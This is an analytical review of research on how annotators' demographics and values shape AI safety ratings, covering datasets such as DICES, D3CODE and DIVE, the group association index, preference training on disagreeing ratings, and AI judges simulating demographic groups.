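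They applied the method to DICES, a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues created without Davani (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). They used the same 350 conversations as Oesterling and colleagues. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The 123 annotators, all based in the United States, answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and the dataset's creators dropped 19 annotators for poor work. In the GRASP analysis, a conversation counted as unsafe for an annotator if that annotator gave at least one "unsafe" answer about it.

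| Group | Annotators | In-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither gender nor age had a significant GAI on its own. White annotators as a whole scored 0.91, but the men were a cohesive group and the women were divided. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the White men's cohesion to their choosing "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. The Asian women agreed with annotators outside their group almost twice as much as with one another, so a developer who recruited a few of them to represent Asian women would get an answer that depended on which women were recruited.

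These groups are very small, though. Nine people cannot represent all White men in the United States, and only the White men's GAI, not the result for Asian women, remained significant after correcting for the number of groups tested.

The ratio can also be high when agreement within a group is weak. In D3CODE, people over 50 in the Sinosphere had a GAI of 2.2, one of the highest in the study, but their in-group agreement was only 0.137. The ratio was high because they agreed with outsiders even less (0.061).

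Prabhakaran and colleagues want developers to use the index when deciding whom to recruit. They rank each demographic axis, such as age or region, by the highest GAI of any group on it. In simulations that Davani and Prabhakaran describe, recruiting more annotators from groups with distinct views caught more of the safety problems that minority groups had flagged, without reducing overall precision. But a high GAI does not mean that the shared view is worth keeping. Annotators who all misread the instructions in the same way would also score above 1, and the GRASP paper leaves separating good disagreement from bad to later work.

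### The "53% less likely" figure

In their 2025 post, Davani and Prabhakaran illustrate group differences with the finding that South Asian women were 53% less likely than White men to call a conversation safe. They attribute this finding to research by Homan and colleagues on intersectionality, the idea that characteristics such as race and gender can have a combined effect that neither has alone. Davani was not an author of that research.

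The figure does not match *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a preprint covering 252 annotators and 1,340 DICES conversations. The preprint does contain a figure of 53.5%, but for a different group and in a different direction. The figure there describes East Asian women, who were less likely than White men to rate a conversation *unsafe*.

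The 53.5% is also a reduction in odds, not probability. It comes from an odds ratio of 0.465 (1 − 0.465 = 0.535). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so cutting even odds by 53.5% lowers the probability from 50% to 32%, a relative fall of about 37%.

The 0.465 figure is the interaction term, the extra effect of being both East Asian and a woman. A full comparison with White men also needs the separate terms for East Asian annotators (0.874) and women (1.274). Multiplying all three gives 0.52, or odds about 48% lower. The same calculation for South Asian women is 1.274 × 1.274 × 1.564 = 2.54, which would make their odds of choosing "safe" about 61% lower than White men's. These numbers are approximate because Homan and colleagues call them odds ratios but describe a probit model, whose coefficients do not convert exactly into odds.

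The post is therefore right about the direction for South Asian women, but its number looks like a mix-up, unless it comes from another account of the research, such as *Intersecting Demographics* (Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor, 2023). The published version, *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024), omits the percentage and says only that South Asian women were substantially more likely than White annotators not to choose "safe".

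The paper also gives reasons for caution about the cause of these differences. Nearly all the South Asian annotators lived in India, so the category mixes ethnicity with nationality. The conversations on which South Asian women differed most from others included some where they may have lacked the cultural context, so some of their unsafe ratings may reflect a missed American reference, for example, rather than different values. Homan and colleagues stress combinations of race and gender, but their models with those combinations predicted ratings about as well as models without them.

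### Demographics as a proxy for values

Aroyo and colleagues use demographics as a stand-in for social experiences that are hard to measure. Researchers disagree about how good a stand-in they are, but few in this debate think that race or age directly determines what someone finds unsafe.

One DICES conversation shows how useful demographic information can be. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. With a panel of three or five, the verdict could easily depend on the panel's racial make-up. In their study of AI-generated images, Rastogi and colleagues likewise call demographics a "crucial proxy" for different viewpoints.

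The argument against modelling annotators as demographic groups is that people within a group vary so much. Davani and colleagues warn that efforts to diversify annotators can reduce people to their demographics. They cite a 2023 paper by Orlikowski and others, who added demographic groups to Davani's multi-annotator model and then argued against modelling annotators as groups. In the paper's title, Orlikowski and others call the mistake an "ecological fallacy", which means inferring something about a person from their group's average.

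D3CODE allows a direct comparison between region and moral values as ways of grouping people, and it does not favour values.

| Grouping | GAI of each group |
|---|---|
| Eight regions | 1.36, 1.31, 1.22, 1.17, 1.15, 1.15, 1.04, 1.00 |
| Six moral clusters | 1.46, 1.05, 1.04, 1.00, 0.97, 0.75 |

Six of the eight regions had a GAI significantly above 1, but only one of the six moral clusters did. That cluster had the highest score of all, so people who share values can sometimes also share judgments. In general, though, Davani and colleagues found that regions were more distinct than moral clusters. This fits poorly with their suggestion that developers should focus on moral foundations instead of demographics. A different questionnaire or clustering method might work better, but this evidence supports using moral scores alongside demographic information, not in place of it.

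Neither grouping predicts an individual's judgments well. Agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, where 0 is chance, though the researchers had picked many of the comments because people disagreed about them. Nigerians agreed with each other slightly more than with Germans, but agreement was low in both cases. Demographics are more useful for recruiting annotators, before anyone has labelled anything.

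Differences in how people use rating scales complicate all these comparisons. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, 2025) examines how annotators' scores change with the severity of a safety violation. If one group saves the top of the scale for threats while another uses it for any insult, their average scores will differ even if they rank every comment in the same order. The GRASP analysis of D3CODE counted a rating of 3 or more as offensive, and a cut-off like that can make a difference in scale use look like a disagreement about whether a comment is offensive.

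A developer who mistook a difference in labels for a difference in values might set different rules for different countries. Davani and colleagues reject that use of their data even where values do differ. They write that a group's tendency to call more content offensive does not necessarily mean that moderation policies should differ for that group, and they do not treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's.

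## Reward training and safety evaluation when annotators disagree

Davani's own experiments cover only classifiers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on ratings from people who disagreed. Each of their 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, rated five responses to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The responses came from a model without safety filters, so that some would be objectionable. About three people rated each response, and their scores differed 85% of the time.

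Ali and colleagues then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of these ratings. They mostly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

The choice of annotators had a small but consistent effect. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. Technical choices had a larger effect, at least on toxicity. In each row below, the first option produced the less toxic model.

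| Choice | Comparison | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ratings | Women's or men's | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
| Handling of disagreement | Every rating or the majority vote | 0.084 |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt and favours the better ones. It is closer to RLHF than DPO is, and it reduced toxicity by only 0.020 here. The results on annotators and disagreement all come from DPO, so they may not hold for reinforcement learning.

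### Does keeping disagreement make a model safer?

The third row of the table seems to strongly support Davani. Compared with an untrained model, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while a majority vote reduced it by 0.158. Ali and colleagues describe this as a 53% advantage and conclude that disagreement contains information about safety.

Averaging the ratings, however, reduced toxicity by 0.229, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result of keeping them all. Like majority voting, averaging leaves one label per response and hides who disagreed. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority voting than for keeping each annotator's judgment. Majority voting may have done worse partly because three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different answers, leaving no majority.

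The amount of training data also varied. Keeping every toxicity rating gave the models 5,475 labels, while keeping one per response gives at most 1,761. Training only on the roughly 260 unanimous responses reduced toxicity by just 0.039, probably in part because there was so little data.

A lower toxicity score is also not quite Davani's goal. GPT-4o-mini applied a single standard of toxicity to every model, so its scores can't show whether the people who would have been outvoted preferred the result.

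### When all the candidate answers are alike

Even a varied group of annotators can only choose among the responses they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, the annotators' choices can't reveal this difference, and a reward model can't learn it.

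To find out how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had picked three to differ in values, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. That figure may be too low, because the main analysis left out cases where someone chose the ordinary Llama answer.

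Drawing four responses from the same model, the usual way to collect preferences, produced at least one traditional response only 15% of the time. The figure rose to 60% when Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked the model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values".

They then tested whether models could learn a given set of values, such as traditional values, from each kind of data. An AI judge picked the response closest to those values, and the researchers trained a model on its choices. With ordinary responses, the trained model beat the original about half the time, no better than chance. With varied responses, it won about 70 to 90% of the time. Varied responses from one model also worked better than ordinary responses from 21 different models.

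The same AI judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate responses but doesn't show that real users would be happier. It does show that the usual advice to recruit more varied annotators is incomplete. The team used its method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreements that InstructGPT's mostly single judgments could not reveal.

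### DIVE and the safety of AI-generated images

Davani worked more directly on safety evaluation when she helped Rastogi and colleagues create DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. The prompts came from a public challenge in which people tried to get a model to produce unsafe images. Of the pairs, 450 concerned bias, 300 sexually explicit content and 250 violence.

The researchers recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 groups, defined by combinations of gender, three age bands and five ethnicities. After they removed careless annotators, 637 remained. Each person judged about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, rating separately how harmful they found the image and how harmful others would find it. People from 20 to 30 of the groups judged each pair. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24.

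Five annotators trained on written safety rules had already judged each pair. They rated 24% of the pairs unsafe by majority vote. Rastogi and colleagues found that these votes missed many of the bias cases that the diverse annotators considered harmful.

The way they selected the images partly explains this. They counted six votes per pair, five from the policy-trained annotators and one from the person who submitted the pair, which was always "unsafe". They gave priority to pairs that split three to three, so only two of the five policy-trained annotators had objected, and then to pairs where only one had. DIVE therefore favours images that most of the policy-trained annotators had passed, and the 24% is a poor guide to how strict such annotators usually are.

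Two automated safety checks provide better evidence because they played no part in the selection. ShieldGemma flagged 25% of the pairs and LlavaGuard 34%. Both checks and the policy-trained majority all passed the same 307 of the 450 bias pairs (68%), compared with 38% of the explicit pairs and 35% of the violent ones. When Rastogi and colleagues compared the checks with the diverse annotators, both checks missed bias more often than explicit content. Stereotypes seem to be a real blind spot, but its size is uncertain because the comparison used the higher of each person's two harm ratings, which makes the diverse annotators look stricter.

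It is also unclear how much demographic variety contributed. The policy-trained annotators applied rules while the others gave opinions, and that difference alone can change labels. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no demographic information about the policy-trained group, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of background.

Differences within the diverse pool were modest. A Black annotator gave a higher harm score than a White annotator with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest annotators compared with the oldest. Groups defined by more than one characteristic were sometimes more distinctive. Black annotators as a whole had a GAI of 1.12, while those aged 18 to 27 had a GAI of about 1.4.

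Small average differences can still change some verdicts. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one ethnic group and five from everyone else. Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 bias pairs (about 6%) that the other panel passed.

### What the annotators meant by harm

*Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), which Davani co-wrote, analyses the 5,372 optional comments that DIVE's annotators left to explain their ratings. A third of the annotators wrote none, and 90 people commented on more than 20 images each, so the comments overrepresent a minority who commented often.

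Many comments were about something other than the content of the image. Annotators described distorted faces as disturbing, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Others judged the prompt, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." A developer who trained an image model on these ratings might partly teach it to draw better faces, which would be useful but isn't what most people mean by safety.

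Annotators rated harm to themselves and harm to others separately, on a scale from 0 to 4. For harm to themselves, Black annotators gave an average of 1.09 and White annotators 0.70. For harm to others, the averages were 1.23 and 1.04, a gap about half as large. If annotators are asked only whether an image is "harmful", each has to decide whom to consider, which may explain some of their disagreement.

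Wang and colleagues checked whether people were simply reacting to pictures of their own group. They removed the 350 sexual or gender-related pairs and compared women with men again, then removed the 200 pairs about race or nationality and compared White with non-White annotators. The differences hardly changed. The more sensitive group also wasn't always the one that objected. For one pair whose prompt involved the n-word, every non-Black annotator called the image unsafe and every Black annotator called it safe.

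The study also examines moral values in the comments, following Davani's earlier work. Comments that expressed Care or Purity tended to have higher harm ratings and slightly more disagreement, similar to the D3CODE results. But an AI model identified the values, and it was unreliable. On a test set of Reddit posts, only 31% of the passages it labelled as Purity expressed it.

Wang and colleagues suggest asking about image quality and safety separately, and distinguishing harm to oneself from harm to others. These changes would cost far less than recruiting hundreds of people, and they would remove some disagreement that does not come from differences in values.

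### Recruiting the people most likely to object

Few developers can afford 20 or more opinions on every item. In their 2025 post, Davani and Prabhakaran cite simulation results for targeted recruitment that match those in *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety* (Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024), which Davani did not co-write.

Parrish and colleagues ran simulations on the 350 DICES conversations. In each run, they used the judgments of all 120 or so annotators on 50 pilot conversations to find which demographic group most often said "unsafe" for each type of harm. They then drew five annotators for each of the other 300 conversations, at least three from that group, and flagged the conversation if any of the five objected. For comparison, they also drew five annotators at random from the same pool.

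Targeting raised recall from 79.5% to 83.0% and lowered precision from 96.5% to 96.3%. Parrish and colleagues calculate that the method needs 7,500 judgments, 18% of the 42,000 needed to ask every annotator about every item.

Randomly selecting five annotators for each of the 300 conversations would need only 1,500 judgments. The pilot therefore added 6,000 judgments for a gain of 3.5 points over random selection, though a larger project could spread that extra work over many more items.

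The precision figure is also nearly meaningless. The researchers counted a conversation as unsafe if at least 10% of all annotators objected, and 92% of conversations met that standard. Flagging every conversation would have given 100% recall and 92% precision.

The method picks whichever group objects most, so more flags are to be expected. The simulation didn't use the GAI, and it measured recall against objections from the whole pool, not specifically from minority groups. The post's claim that targeting catches more of the problems that minority groups flag therefore goes beyond what the simulation showed. Targeting is a sensible way to find possible problems for closer review, but it is weaker evidence that the final labels represent everyone fairly.

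### Can AI judges stand in for people?

A cheaper option is to ask a language model how members of a group would respond. In the DIVE test described earlier, adding a demographic profile to the prompt moved a small model's ratings somewhat closer to people's. Adding examples of human ratings did not improve them further overall. With the profile alone, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's was about 0.22 to 0.25 for every gender, age and ethnic group. These similar results don't show whether the model had learned anything about particular groups, since a prompt to play any person at all might have improved its ratings.

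In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly with 23 models. The models rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, and the researchers compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of answers from real people in each group. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for how far apart the answers are on the five-point scale.

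Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. GPT-4o-mini, the AI judge in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, was not among the 23 models, but if it has the same leaning, it may have favoured the models trained on White participants' ratings.

Adding a profile often made models less similar to real annotators. When models trained to follow instructions judged offensiveness as a Black annotator, their similarity to real Black annotators fell by 0.074, which is like moving about 30% of the answers one step further away on a five-point scale (0.074 × 4 ≈ 0.30). For Black women, the fall was 0.087. Models without instruction training became more similar to nearly every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction training causes the problem.

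They attribute the errors to stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated texts 0.052 more offensive than average, but asking models to answer as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.080. Women rated texts only 0.003 more offensive than average, but asking models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039.

These results are compatible with DIVE's. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings, so a model that exaggerated every rating by the same amount would keep its correlation even though its ratings would be further from the ones people gave. A developer who needs to know whether an image crosses a threshold should care about the ratings themselves.

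Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make the case for AI judges. They ask models to estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, instead of asking them to answer as a member. A randomly chosen woman reports her own opinion accurately, but one opinion is a poor estimate of what women in general think. The model's estimate is better if

(model's average error)² + variance of its estimates < variance of opinion within the group.

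In their test, at least 50 members of each group judged 120 comments. A single model estimate was closer to the group's true percentage than a single person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's judgments.

That is useful for a company that can afford only one or two annotators per item, but it is an easy standard to meet. If a comment divides a group evenly, a poll of three to five members will typically be off by 22 to 29 percentage points. Polling more people would reduce that error, while asking the same model again helps much less because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

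The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Amin and colleagues got their best results for broad gender groups, but they too found larger errors for less common racial groups and narrow combinations of characteristics. They recommend human annotators for such groups, and wherever people have a legitimate claim to take part in the decision. Their method estimates only a group's average, so it would miss the disagreements within groups that Davani's work emphasises.

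One compromise is to use models where they do well and pay human annotators for the rest. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, spend a small annotation budget mainly on the groups for which model estimates are worst. This improved estimates for those groups compared with spreading the budget evenly. The method still requires enough human judgments to discover where the models fail.

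### Three kinds of pluralism and one decision

Better data do not settle how an AI system should use them. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three goals. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable model can answer from a chosen perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

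Davani's aim of controllable AI is closest to steerability. Her multi-annotator model could serve this aim if a developer chose which heads to count. Together, the heads also estimate a distribution of opinion, though only among the annotators whose labels trained them. DIVE can test whether a model reproduces the spread of views within a group, but its 30 groups are equal in size by design, so its overall results do not represent any country's population.

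Her methods are less useful for Overton pluralism, which usually requires a written answer instead of a label. Other researchers are working on it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give several perspectives. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, found that models covered fewer views after a user revealed their own.

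Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that, depending on the goal, developers must first decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a user may select, or which population a model should match. They add that a model matching a population would also repeat that population's harmful opinions, in proportion to how common they are.

The difficulty is greatest when only one output is possible. Suppose a platform has to decide whether to show everyone the image that all the Black annotators called safe and all the others called unsafe. Presenting a range of answers doesn't help, because the platform can't both show and hide the image. Steering requires it to pick a perspective. Matching the split among DIVE's annotators would mean blocking the image about four times in five, which is arbitrary because the image is the same each time. A majority vote would block it every time, against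 the unanimous view of the annotators from the group the slur targets.

Davani and Prabhakaran's suggestion of a human-rights baseline is a partial answer. It could stop a platform from permitting threats against a minority just because most annotators saw nothing wrong with them. It wouldn't settle the case of this image, where one side could appeal to free expression and the other to protection from discrimination. The platform would still have to choose, but the transparency they ask for would at least let users know which values guided the choice.
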